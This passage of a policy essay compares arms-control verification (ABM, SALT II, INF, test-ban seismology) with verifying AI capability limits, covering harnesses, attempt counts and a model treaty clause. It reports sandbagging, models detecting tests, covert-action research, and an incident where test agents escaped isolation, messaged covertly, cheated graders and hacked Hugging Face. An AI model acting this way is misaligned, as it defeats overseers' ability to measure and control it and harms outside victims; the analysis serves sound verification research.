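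The parties dropped the capability test for interceptors in space and banned them outright. American officials explained that nobody could tell a theater interceptor in space from a strategic one. A strategic missile spends longer outside the atmosphere, so a space weapon that could hit a theater missile could hit a strategic one more easily. Banning both was therefore the only workable rule. The United States gave up little at the time because it had no plans for such weapons.

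A separate agreement on openness covered two US systems, THAAD and a Navy system, and the Russian and Ukrainian S-300V. Each country would announce tests against ballistic targets in advance and supply technical data every year, including the highest speed an interceptor had demonstrated. Countries could also choose to invite the others to watch a test.

The agreements never took effect. Clinton planned to send them to the Senate once the Russian parliament had approved START II, a treaty to reduce strategic weapons. The parliament did so in April 2000, but Clinton left office without submitting them. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on December 13, 2001, and the United States left six months later, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The Bush administration wanted to defend the whole country, which the treaty prohibited regardless of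 where the line for theater defenses was drawn. The episode shows that rivals could negotiate a mixed standard, but not whether it would have survived a serious dispute.

### Whom did each standard suit?

The demonstrated standard suited whichever country owned the disputed weapon. In 1972 the disputed weapons were Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, and the United States wanted to restrict capability as well as testing. By 1993 the disputed weapon was American, and the two countries had switched positions.

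Some experts seem to have changed sides too. Payne and colleagues alleged that critics of the American proposal had relied on the demonstrated standard in the 1970s to dismiss worries about Soviet air defenses. Faggioli quotes a 1980s paper in which Postol and others played down the strategic value of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile that could also intercept theater missiles. Payne and Faggioli both argued for the American proposal, so they had a reason to look for inconsistency. An expert could also have held both views honestly if THAAD was more capable than the Soviet systems.

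Each country's proposed limits closely matched its own weapons programs. The United States drew its line at 5 kilometers per second, the speed of the fastest theater missile it wanted to practice against. Russia's limit of 3 kilometers per second on interceptors would have allowed THAAD, at about 2.8, but ruled out two U.S. Navy options at between 4 and 4.8. Russia also wanted to allow nuclear-armed theater interceptors, which it might have built itself. Under the final terms, five of the six main American programs qualified for automatic clearance, and the United States cleared the sixth through its own review.

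Yet a favorable standard did not make the agreements popular in Washington. Some members of Congress expected the Pentagon to "dumb down" its interceptors to avoid arguments with Russia, and others objected to any limit on theater defenses. Supporters of the ABM Treaty complained that the new terms allowed too much. A government that negotiates a favorable definition may still face opposition in its own legislature to the limits it accepted.

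### Counting a whole type after one test

The SALT II treaty of 1979 used a demonstrated standard for a different problem. Both countries had missiles that could carry several warheads and aim each at a separate target. They could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The treaty limited each country to 1,200 launchers of missiles with multiple warheads, so the negotiators needed a rule for which launchers to count.

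The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that if a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. This applied even if the country had also tested the type with one warhead, or a particular missile had only one on board. They applied the same principle to launchers. The Soviet Union accepted that some silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, would count toward the limit even though they held single-warhead missiles, because the silos resembled those built for missiles with several warheads.

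The type rule was designed to prevent missed breaches, even if that meant some false alarms. A country with single-warhead missiles of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads lost part of its allowance, but it couldn't hide extra warheads among them. Both countries could tolerate the false alarms because they knew about them in advance and could avoid them by not testing a new type with multiple warheads.

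The negotiators also anticipated that a country might practice releasing more warheads than its missiles officially carried. A clause in Law Insider's *Second Agreed Statement Sample Clauses* limits the number of release maneuvers in a test flight to the number of warheads established for that missile. A missile that released ten warheads and then performed four more release maneuvers without releasing anything would have shown that it could release fourteen. The Senate never approved SALT II. Both governments said they would respect its main limits anyway, but the United States abandoned them in 1986.

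### Range on paper and range in the tank

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It defined the range of any ballistic missile it didn't list by name as the greatest distance to which the owner had tested it. For a cruise missile, which flies like an airplane, range meant the distance it could cover in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel, whether or not it had ever flown that far.

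The cruise missile rule is close to an elicitable standard. It defines range as the distance a missile would cover if it flew until its fuel ran out, and this procedure has a natural end point because a tank holds only so much fuel. One likely reason the rule for ballistic missiles differs is that they follow a predictable arc that others can track from far away, while a cruise missile flies low and can turn, so a test may reveal little about how far it could go.

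Russia later showed how a state could use a rule based on tested range to escape a ban. In 2012 it flew a new ballistic missile, the RS-26, about 5,800 kilometers, just over the INF limit. It then tested the missile at about 2,000 kilometers, well within the banned range. Because only the longest flight counted, American officials treated the RS-26 as an intercontinental missile, which the INF Treaty did not cover.

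The treaty ended over a cruise missile that the United States accused Russia of testing illegally in 2014 and later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then flown the same missile from a mobile ground launcher, but to less than 500 kilometers. Each set of flights looked legal by itself, but according to Coats, Russia used the two together to develop a missile that could fly a prohibited distance from a mobile launcher.

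Russia replied that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers, and in January 2019 it showed foreign officers a launcher and a missile canister. The United States did not attend, saying that a stationary exhibit could not prove the missile's range. NATO governments accepted the American finding, but the United States never published the flight data behind it, so outsiders could not check the claim. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

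Both governments knew throughout the dispute what "until fuel exhaustion" meant, but they still disagreed about the missile's range because neither would give the other enough access or evidence to settle it. An AI agreement could have the same problem even if its drafters specified the testing method perfectly.

### How Kazakhstan's rock exaggerated Soviet explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each country estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, which reach instruments thousands of kilometers away. However, the same explosion produces a different signal in different rock. The hot upper mantle under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the wave than the old, cold rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

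Seismologists relate a signal's magnitude, m, to the yield in kilotons, Y, with a formula for each site. Commonly cited versions are:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would register a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. Applying the Nevada formula to the Soviet magnitude would give a yield of more than 450 kilotons, over three times the limit. American agencies corrected for this effect but disagreed about the size of the correction. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists thought that a larger correction would put the tests under the limit. The CIA changed its method in 1986, which reduced its estimates of Soviet yields.

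The governments could reduce the uncertainty only by measuring the same explosions together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk in September. The visitors lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield. Seismologists could then compare that yield with the signal at distant stations and check the correction for Semipalatinsk. A single explosion couldn't calibrate the correction for every kind of rock at the site, but it gave both countries a yield measurement without either having to trust the other's figures.

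In 1990 the two governments added a new protocol to the treaty that allowed measurement beside the bomb for tests planned above 50 kilotons and site inspections for those above 35. The treaty came into force that December, after the Soviet Union's last test, and the United States stopped testing in 1992, so the governments made little use of these arrangements.

The governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. This was sensible because a country aiming for 150 kilotons could overshoot, and its rival's estimate might also be wrong. But the tolerance could not settle a dispute over a systematic error, which would make test after test look illegal.

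### What carries over to AI

A tester who used the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 would underestimate GPT-6 Astra as consistently as the Nevada seismic formula overestimated Soviet bombs. Rivals could look for such errors by testing the same model together, as the two governments did with a bomb. But they would have to repeat the comparison for each new model, which may respond differently to the same harness, whereas Nevada's rock stayed the same from one test to the next.

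The type rule could also apply to AI, since exact copies of a model share its capabilities and one test result could count for all of them. But a missile type was tied to its hardware, whereas a developer can change a model's harness or train the model further overnight. An agreement would have to specify when such a change creates a new type.

Rivals could also observe missile and nuclear tests from a distance. A missile flies hundreds of kilometers, and seismometers on other continents can detect an underground explosion. An AI evaluation runs on servers that may be doing other work for the same company. A satellite can show that a data center is drawing power, but not whether its chips are processing customer requests or running a simulated network attack. A ban like the ABM Treaty's on concealing activities from national technical means would have little effect, because those means can't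 detect an ordinary evaluation even when nobody hides it. A state would learn of its rival's results only if the rival reported them, somebody leaked them, or inspectors got inside the data center.

Limits on testing restrained missile programs because armed forces were unlikely to rely on an interceptor for a country's defense if it had never been tested against the right kind of target. A country that obeyed the limit of 5 kilometers per second had less data and less confidence in its weapon. An AI model can be misused without any formal testing, because an attacker can try it on a real network and, if the attempt fails, try again for a few dollars. An AI agreement that copied the ABM Treaty's rule by banning tests would therefore stop developers from discovering a model's dangerous capabilities without removing those capabilities or doing much to hinder attackers.

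## Can a limit on demonstrated capability be enforced?

The ABM Treaty limited what each country could test. An AI agreement based on demonstrated capability would instead have to let developers test freely and impose restrictions once a result crossed an agreed threshold. Its main attraction is that both governments can verify a recorded result. If a developer's logs record that a model completed 63 percent of a set of intrusion tasks, inspectors from both governments can read the logs, check which model and harness produced them, and run the tasks again. Neither government has to accept a theory about what the model might do in other conditions, and neither can accuse the other over a capability that nobody has seen.

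The standard also relies only on high scores, which are harder to fake than low ones. A developer can easily make a strong model score poorly, but only a strong model can solve hundreds of new intrusion tasks without cheating.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. One former company researcher called such a line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Others saw a drawback in that simplicity, including a forecaster at a nonprofit who said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it.

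This warning applies especially to the demonstrated standard, because inspectors can only check a result against an exact line. A score of 60 percent on a set of intrusion tasks is exact, but governments fear a model that breaks into a power company's network. The researchers interviewed were split on red lines, and one at a leading company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". They were discussing AI that automates AI research, and the problem is probably smaller for hacking, where a test can closely resemble the harm. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the interviews are better evidence of why researchers object than of how many do.

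### Five ways to stay under the line

The simplest way for a state to comply with a limit on demonstrated capability is not to test its models. If nobody has recorded a result above the limit, the model complies, and the government can truthfully say it knows of no breach.

A government that wants to know what its models can do could test them in secret. It might report the results of a company's ordinary tests while a military agency ran harder ones. The agreement would presumably prohibit this, but outsiders can't detect an evaluation from a distance.

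A developer that knew how its model's hacking score rose with the token budget could also choose a budget that kept the score just under the limit, then report both the budget and the score accurately.

Sandbagging produces a false score instead of an incomplete one. The developer may arrange it, or the model may underperform without the developer's knowledge.

Finally, a developer could divide a capability among several systems. For example, one system might find flaws in software and another might exploit them, with each scoring below the limit on a test of complete intrusions. Together they would exceed the limit, but testing each system separately would not show this.

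### Why the party that looks pays

Suppose a developer thinks a thorough test has probability p of putting its new model over the line. Crossing the line would bring restrictions that cost the developer C, while the knowledge gained from the test is worth V. A developer that considers only its own interests will test when V is greater than p × C. If V is $20 million and C is $500 million, it will test only if it thinks the chance of crossing is below 4 percent. For a given V and C, the developer therefore has less incentive to test a model it thinks is more likely to be dangerous. V may rise with p, since a developer has more to learn about a model that worries it, but it may not rise as fast as the expected cost.

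Under a limit on demonstrated capability, each state would prefer to test its models less than its rival does. If one state tests thoroughly and the other doesn't, the first will face restrictions on its models, while the second can freely use comparable ones. The first state's test results will also show its rival how far its developers have come.

Chance adds to the penalty for testing more, even if everyone is honest. Suppose the limit is 60 percent on a test of 50 tasks, and two developers each have a model that would succeed on 55 percent of such tasks in the long run. A developer that runs the test once has about a 29 percent chance of recording a score of 60 percent or more. A developer that runs five independent versions has about an 81 percent chance of recording at least one such score. Both models should be under the limit, but the more careful developer is nearly three times as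 likely to face restrictions. The parties could fix this by averaging all the results obtained with the same method instead of counting the highest, so that more testing would make the score more accurate.

A developer would have less reason to look for a dangerous capability if it expected finding one to lead to a ban. Even without a ban, a worrying result can disrupt a developer's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company determined during development that Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its own safety policy. OpenAI then encrypted saved versions of the model, restricted access to them, and paused work that didn't meet its new security rules. OpenAI looked for the capability anyway, but it could still release Astra with safeguards, which it did in September 2026.

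Negotiators could reduce C by making the consequences gradual, with reporting and security duties near the line and prohibitions only well above it. Almost all of Field and colleagues' participants favored some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. Milder consequences would encourage testing but do less to restrain a dangerous model.

Outside testers can add to the record without the developer's consent, but usually only once a model is on sale. In the interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep more of their advanced coding and research systems for internal use. The most common reason was to keep an advantage over competitors, followed by a shortage of computing power to serve customers. Others thought companies would need the revenue from selling these systems. If the majority is right, outsiders will have the least chance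 to test the most important models.

### Can models recognize a test and hold back?

A model can underperform selectively if its developer tells it to, or if it can distinguish a test from ordinary use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* covers a study by Needham and colleagues that measured how well models make this distinction, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 overall. On tasks in which it acted as an agent, it scored 0.95, and people scored 0.996. In ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and people scored 0.81.

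Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) presents research with the evaluation organization Apollo Research on "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. It reports that training against covert actions cut their rate from 13 to 0.4 percent for the model o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, but the models also recognized tests more often. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning and decreased when they added such thoughts. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests. In conversations that represented real use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent, although OpenAI measured this differently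 and warns against a direct comparison.

Covert actions concern a model's honesty, so these results don't show that o3 hid a dangerous skill. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports more direct evidence from Astra, which could underperform on evaluations without being caught when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. Transformer quotes the system card's conclusion that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it". Apollo, which tested Astra before its release, found that the model recognized tests so often that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

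OpenAI emphasizes that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. This is reassuring when a developer wants to test its model honestly, but much less so for a treaty, because a state that wanted a low score could give its model the same instruction.

There is less evidence that models sandbag without being told to. One OpenAI researcher said publicly that he was very worried Astra was already doing so on some safety-related tasks, but this is a suspicion rather than a measurement. Models that suspect a test also don't always act cautiously. AISI put Astra in a simulation modeled on real security incidents from the summer. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, but still wrote malicious code and invented false identities to get that code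 accepted.

A limit on demonstrated capability cannot be enforced against successful sandbagging, because the low score is the only one on record. Testers who suspect sandbagging must try to elicit the hidden capability, and the result then depends on how hard they try, as it does under an elicitable standard.

### Compulsory tests and whole families

If an agreement makes tests compulsory, a state can no longer comply by not testing its models, because skipping a test is itself a breach. Inspectors can also check for a missing report much more easily than for a hidden capability. The parties would still need to decide when tests are due. Testing only before public release would miss internal models, including one that OpenAI never intended to release and that was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Testing would have to begin during training and continue through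 internal use. It would also cover only declared models, so the parties would need another way to find undeclared ones.

A testing schedule works only if it specifies how thorough each test must be as well as when it must happen. Otherwise, a developer could run a weak test on time. Once the parties agree on the harness, the token budget and the number of attempts, the test measures what those methods can elicit, so the demonstrated standard becomes an elicitable one in practice. Compulsory tests also need strict containment, because testers often reduce a model's safeguards to find the limit of its ability.

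The parties could also count a whole family of models as over the limit once one member exceeds it, as SALT II did with types of missile. This would prevent developers from testing a weak version and using a stronger one. The family would have to include exact copies, versions with further training, and smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs (distillation). A doctoral student in the interviews expected companies to keep their largest models private and sell cheaper models distilled from them. In that case, the rule would restrict a private model only if one of the cheaper models distilled from it exceeded the limit.

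Without compulsory tests, the family rule makes the incentive problem worse. One positive result would restrict several models instead of one, so C would be larger and the developer would have more reason to avoid testing. An agreement should therefore include both remedies. Neither covers a capability divided among unrelated systems, which the parties would have to test in combination.

### Insiders and spies

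Secret tests involve engineers, managers and officials, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and staff interviews are likely to be effective, and note that such programs have strong precedents. These methods suit the demonstrated standard particularly well because an informant only has to report that a test took place and what the score was, without judging what a model could do.

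A whistleblower can report only what somebody in the organization has noticed and understood. Late in May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen. A state could also prosecute an employee who reported such information to a rival government. An agreement could require each state to let inspectors interview staff in private and to protect those who speak. These measures would make a large secret testing program risky, but a government could still run a small one with a few people it trusted.

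Intelligence agencies might obtain test records by recruiting a source or breaking into a network. Scher and Thiergart expect hidden data centers to be difficult to detect, so the agencies might not know where to look. A record could convince a government that its rival is cheating, but the government might be unable to publish it without exposing the source. Outsiders would then have to take its word, as they did with the American accusation over Russia's 9M729 missile.

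### The Hugging Face attack as a demonstration

The parties could also count what a model does in the real world as demonstrated capability, even if no one meant to test for it. A developer whose model had broken into a company could not then rely on a low test score or the lack of one. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how this might work.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks, on several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, and they were supposed to work separately. They got around both restrictions and used an internal software service as a message board. While looking for solutions to the tasks, they broke into Hugging Face.

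| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent gains unauthorized internet access | An OpenAI team sees signs late in May |
| July 11–12 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems | Hugging Face detects an intrusion within days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public learns that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose |
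| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | OpenAI knows of suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone, including rival governments |

The attack demonstrated more than an ordinary test could. Earlier attackers had used AI to write code or automate individual tasks (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026), but here agents carried out the whole intrusion. They exploited previously unknown flaws, stole credentials and gained control of several groups of servers. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the hacking abilities AISI had measured in simulations "do apply in real-world settings". The agents would have crossed a treaty line defined as "breaks into a protected network without human direction".

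A government that saw only the ExploitGym scores would have had no sign that the models had broken into another company, which is the kind of gap the forecaster in the interviews had warned about. Most of the agents already had the correct answers through cheating, but they continued the attack because they wrongly believed that the grading software also checked how they had found them. Continuing the attack did not improve their scores.

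Real-world conduct also shows what systems can do together. OpenAI found that the agents had increased their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone" by sharing discoveries. An internal research model drove most of the July attack, while agents running the public model GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one exploit and copied some private data. The parties would have to decide whether to restrict the internal model, both models, or any large group of cooperating agents. They might also disagree over whether the capability shown in the attack reached the limit. OpenAI defines its Critical level partly as the ability to exploit new flaws across "many well-protected systems", and calls Astra its first model to reach that level, which implies that it doesn't place the models behind the July attack there.

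Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that even the victim of an attack may be unable to identify the model behind it. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, but it didn't know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. The attackers were in fact models that OpenAI was testing internally. Before that was known, another government might have been blamed, since some of the most capable downloadable models are Chinese, including the one Hugging Face used for its analysis.

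The blogger Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face, the victim, to revoke credentials OpenAI's agents had obtained, and only then learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Outsiders then had limited means of checking OpenAI's account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI. OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded May and June, when the agents first got around their restrictions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges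 that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to get even six days unless a treaty guaranteed them access.

A rival state could have used the attack as proof of capability from July 21, ten days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and eight weeks after they first reached the internet. But it could not have counted on getting that proof, which depended on the victim noticing the attack and publishing what it knew, and on the developer admitting responsibility, which it did the day after making the connection. Under a treaty, the same admission could have put the United States in breach. A state whose own hackers used a model deliberately would have a strong reason to deny it, and if a model designed a pathogen or automated AI research inside a laboratory, there might be no victim to report it.

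Negotiators could require states to report incidents within a few days, preserve the logs and admit joint investigators. They could also set a lighter penalty for reported incidents than for concealed ones. If a state thinks its rival has a 20 percent chance of discovering a concealed incident, the penalty for concealment must be more than five times the penalty for reporting to give the state a reason to report. The chance of discovery may be much higher when a model attacks a foreign company that publishes its findings. Inside a closed laboratory it could be 1 percent, and the penalty for concealment would have to be more than a hundred times the penalty for reporting.

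## What would two rivals have to agree on to test for elicitable capability?

Under an elicitable standard, a state can't comply by declining to test, but the limit is only as definite as the list of agreed testing methods. Two governments that signed a limit of "60 percent on network-intrusion tasks" and left the testing protocol for later would have agreed on very little.

### Three friendly testers, one model

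Even allies can get different test results when they leave details open. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean governments' AI safety institutes ran the same tests on Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. All three belonged to the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes what happened.

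On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore recorded 89.9 percent, the United Kingdom 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that their software differed in how it picked out the model's final answer and how much text it let the model write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

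The scores also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, but this time because the teams prompted the model differently. The British team gave basic instructions and recorded 73.3. Singapore added four examples and recorded 77.5. The American team spent more time refining its instructions, had the model reason step by step, and recorded 82.7. None of the teams had made a mistake. If a treaty had set the limit at 80, the three allies would have disagreed about whether the model complied, because only the American score was above it.

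These were easy tests, so the gaps are weak evidence of how far apart testers' scores would be on hacking tests. The teams also met every week and had no stake in the score. A rival might refuse to share its code and would want its own models to score low. The network suggested that testers register their methods before they see any results. Under a treaty, this would stop either state from choosing the method that gave the answer it wanted.

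### What the protocol has to contain

A developer keeps many versions of a model, including snapshots saved during training and the finished product. The finished product has usually had safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. If testers count refusals as failures, they measure the safety training rather than the model's skill. Refusals hinder an attacker who can only use the public product, but someone who has the model file can remove them with further training. The protocol should therefore require a version without refusals and check that the developer removed them properly, for example by voiding any test in which more than 1 percent of attempts end in a refusal.

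The parties also have to decide when in a model's development to test it. American and Chinese domestic rules give them little to build on. The American framework completed in August is voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) reports that no rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access while a model is in training.

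The tools a model is given affect how many tokens it uses on a task as well as how often it succeeds. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union's AI Office of two downloadable models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. When the testers took away the tool for running Python programs, the models usually found another way to run them, and success fell only slightly. But on Intercode, one model's token use grew about 13-fold and the other's about 120-fold. Under a low token limit, a missing tool could turn many successes into failures.

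The budget should cover tokens, elapsed time and the testers' working hours, since the American team's extra work on its instructions probably raised its SQuAD2.0 score. Running out of tokens doesn't necessarily mean the budget was too small. One model in the hacking tests used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit produced almost no more successes because the model kept repeating itself. Seah and colleagues recommend first trying several limits on a comparable model, then setting the limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping.

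If the protocol allows further training, it must limit the number of examples and the computing power, and state who supplies the examples. A tester who brings thousands of worked examples of network attacks may be teaching the model to hack rather than finding out whether it already can. The tested state may also object to its rival's data being used to train a model it will keep, or the rival may object to handing the data over.

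Nobody has settled who is qualified to test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators work without a uniform set of rules. The parties could give each team a model with a hidden skill, like the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built, and admit only teams that elicit the skill. Passing this test would be better evidence than academic degrees that a team can elicit a capability.

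Scoring rules have to cover cheating, which METR normally counts as failure, and broken tasks. In one Intercode puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" that was really called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the logs found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. Dropping broken tasks can change the verdict. A model that solves 28 of 50 tasks scores 56 percent, or 62 percent if the testers discard five broken tasks that it failed. The parties should therefore agree on which tasks work before anyone sees the results.

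They should also prefer tasks that a computer can score exactly, such as retrieving a hidden piece of text. For less clear-cut tasks, testers often use another AI model as a judge. In the same exercise's tests of fraud and data leaks, two such judges disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

### Ten attempts or fifty?

The number of attempts a test allows can decide whether a model is legal. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

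| Success rate in one run | At least once in 10 runs | At least once in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 97.2% | Almost 100% |

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the capability line is 60. A model always solves 35 of the tasks, solves each of another 35 in 10 percent of runs, and never solves the remaining 30. It scores 38.5 on average in a single run. If the testers allow ten attempts and count a task as solved after one success, its expected score is 57.8, just under the line, though luck would put it over in roughly one test out of four. With fifty attempts, the same model's expected score is 69.8, well over the line.

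Real runs aren't fully independent. In one Intercode puzzle, the test environment couldn't download a necessary file and both models failed all ten times, so forty more attempts would probably have failed too.

The choice of rule would have affected a large share of the Intercode tasks. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49 percent of the tasks, and the other model did so for 57 percent. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. They also found that the uncertainty in the average score stopped shrinking after about five attempts. Five attempts may therefore be enough for a rule based on averages, but a rule that requires only one success has no such stopping point because the score can keep rising with every attempt.

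The better rule depends on the threat, because an intruder who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, while one whose first failure alerts the defenders needs a high success rate. Cost is unlikely to determine a state's choice. Fifty attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $50,000, at the average of about $10 a run that AISI reported for its larger token budget.

### A model clause

A short clause for a limit on hacking ability might read:

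Two rivals could agree that a declared model exceeds the line if it completes at least 60 of the 100 tasks in a test, with ten attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. One successful attempt would be enough to complete a task. The state that holds the model would supply its most capable version, without refusals, and a recommended harness, though testers could use their own harness instead. Testers could also train the model further on up to 1,000 worked examples, none of which solves a task in the test. An attempt that obtains the answer by forbidden means would count as a failure, unless the model broke into another system to get it. A joint panel would update these terms every six months and settle disputes within 30 days, and a result would stand until the panel overturned it.

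Almost every phrase gives one side something to contest.

| Wording | Objection from the tested state | Objection from the testing state |
|---|---|---|
| "most capable version" | It exposes unreleased work | The holder decides which version that is |
| "without refusals" | It creates a more dangerous model that someone could steal | The holder may remove them badly |
| "at least one of ten attempts" | It rewards luck | A real attacker can try thousands of times |
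| "1,000 worked examples" | They teach the model a new skill | A serious attacker would use more |
| "broke into another system" | A flaw in the test software could put the model in breach | Cheating without a break-in may require the same skill |
| "stands until the panel overturns it" | A faulty test would restrict a sound model | Without this rule, the holder could delay indefinitely |

The United States and China would each test in some cases and be tested in others, which should moderate their demands. But the leading American companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers, where they can add filters and monitor users, so Washington could argue that those protections should count. Some of the most capable downloadable models are Chinese, and a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, so Beijing would probably prefer to test every model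 without its protections, as the clause does.

With equal numbers from each country, the panel could deadlock, and the tester would then win under the last sentence of the clause. A chair from a third country could break the tie, but both governments would have to let a foreigner rule on their most advanced technology. The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission avoided this problem because it was a forum for raising complaints and did not rule on them.

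### Fixed rules or open-ended ones?

A fixed protocol gives both states certainty, but it lets a developer know exactly what to prepare for. A developer that knew the token limit could train its model to waste tokens on hard hacking tasks or to give up early. Either behavior could be mistaken for an ordinary weakness. In the international hacking tests, one model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and the other gave up in about 40 percent of its failed runs under the standard instructions. Nobody is known to have trained either model to do this.

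Fixed protocols also go out of date. Seah and colleagues had good evidence that 2.5 million tokens were enough for the two models they tested in 2025. But in AISI's later tests, the strongest newer models could complete far longer hacking tasks with 50 million tokens. Tests under a treaty that had adopted the 2.5-million-token limit would soon have missed much of what new models could do. Even the six-month updates in the model clause could be too slow, since AISI's more recent estimates of the doubling time for hacking horizons are shorter than six months.

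An open-ended protocol would require testers to use the best methods available at the time. It wouldn't go out of date, but the parties could argue about every test. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires "state of the art" methods for modeling risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define the term and that experts have no consensus on it. A regulator can eventually impose an interpretation on a company, but neither the United States nor China could impose one on the other. The testing state could keep asking for more time and other methods without ever giving the tested state a final result.

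The parties could combine the two by adding a limited search to a fixed test. After the fixed test, the testers might get 200 working hours to try any method that the training limits allow. If they found one that put the model over the line, the other state's testers would repeat it on fresh tasks to rule out a lucky result. The panel would then add the method to the protocol, and both states would retest their models within, say, 90 days. Under this rule, the new harness that brought the fictional model Heron to 63 percent would lead to a retest instead of immediately counting as a breach.

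This arrangement would leave the states less to argue about, but it wouldn't settle everything. They would still have to negotiate the number of hours, and a tester that found a powerful method might keep it secret to use against its rival's computer networks. A developer could also prepare for the fixed test and hope that the tester wouldn't find what it had hidden within 200 hours.

### Questions the tested side can't see

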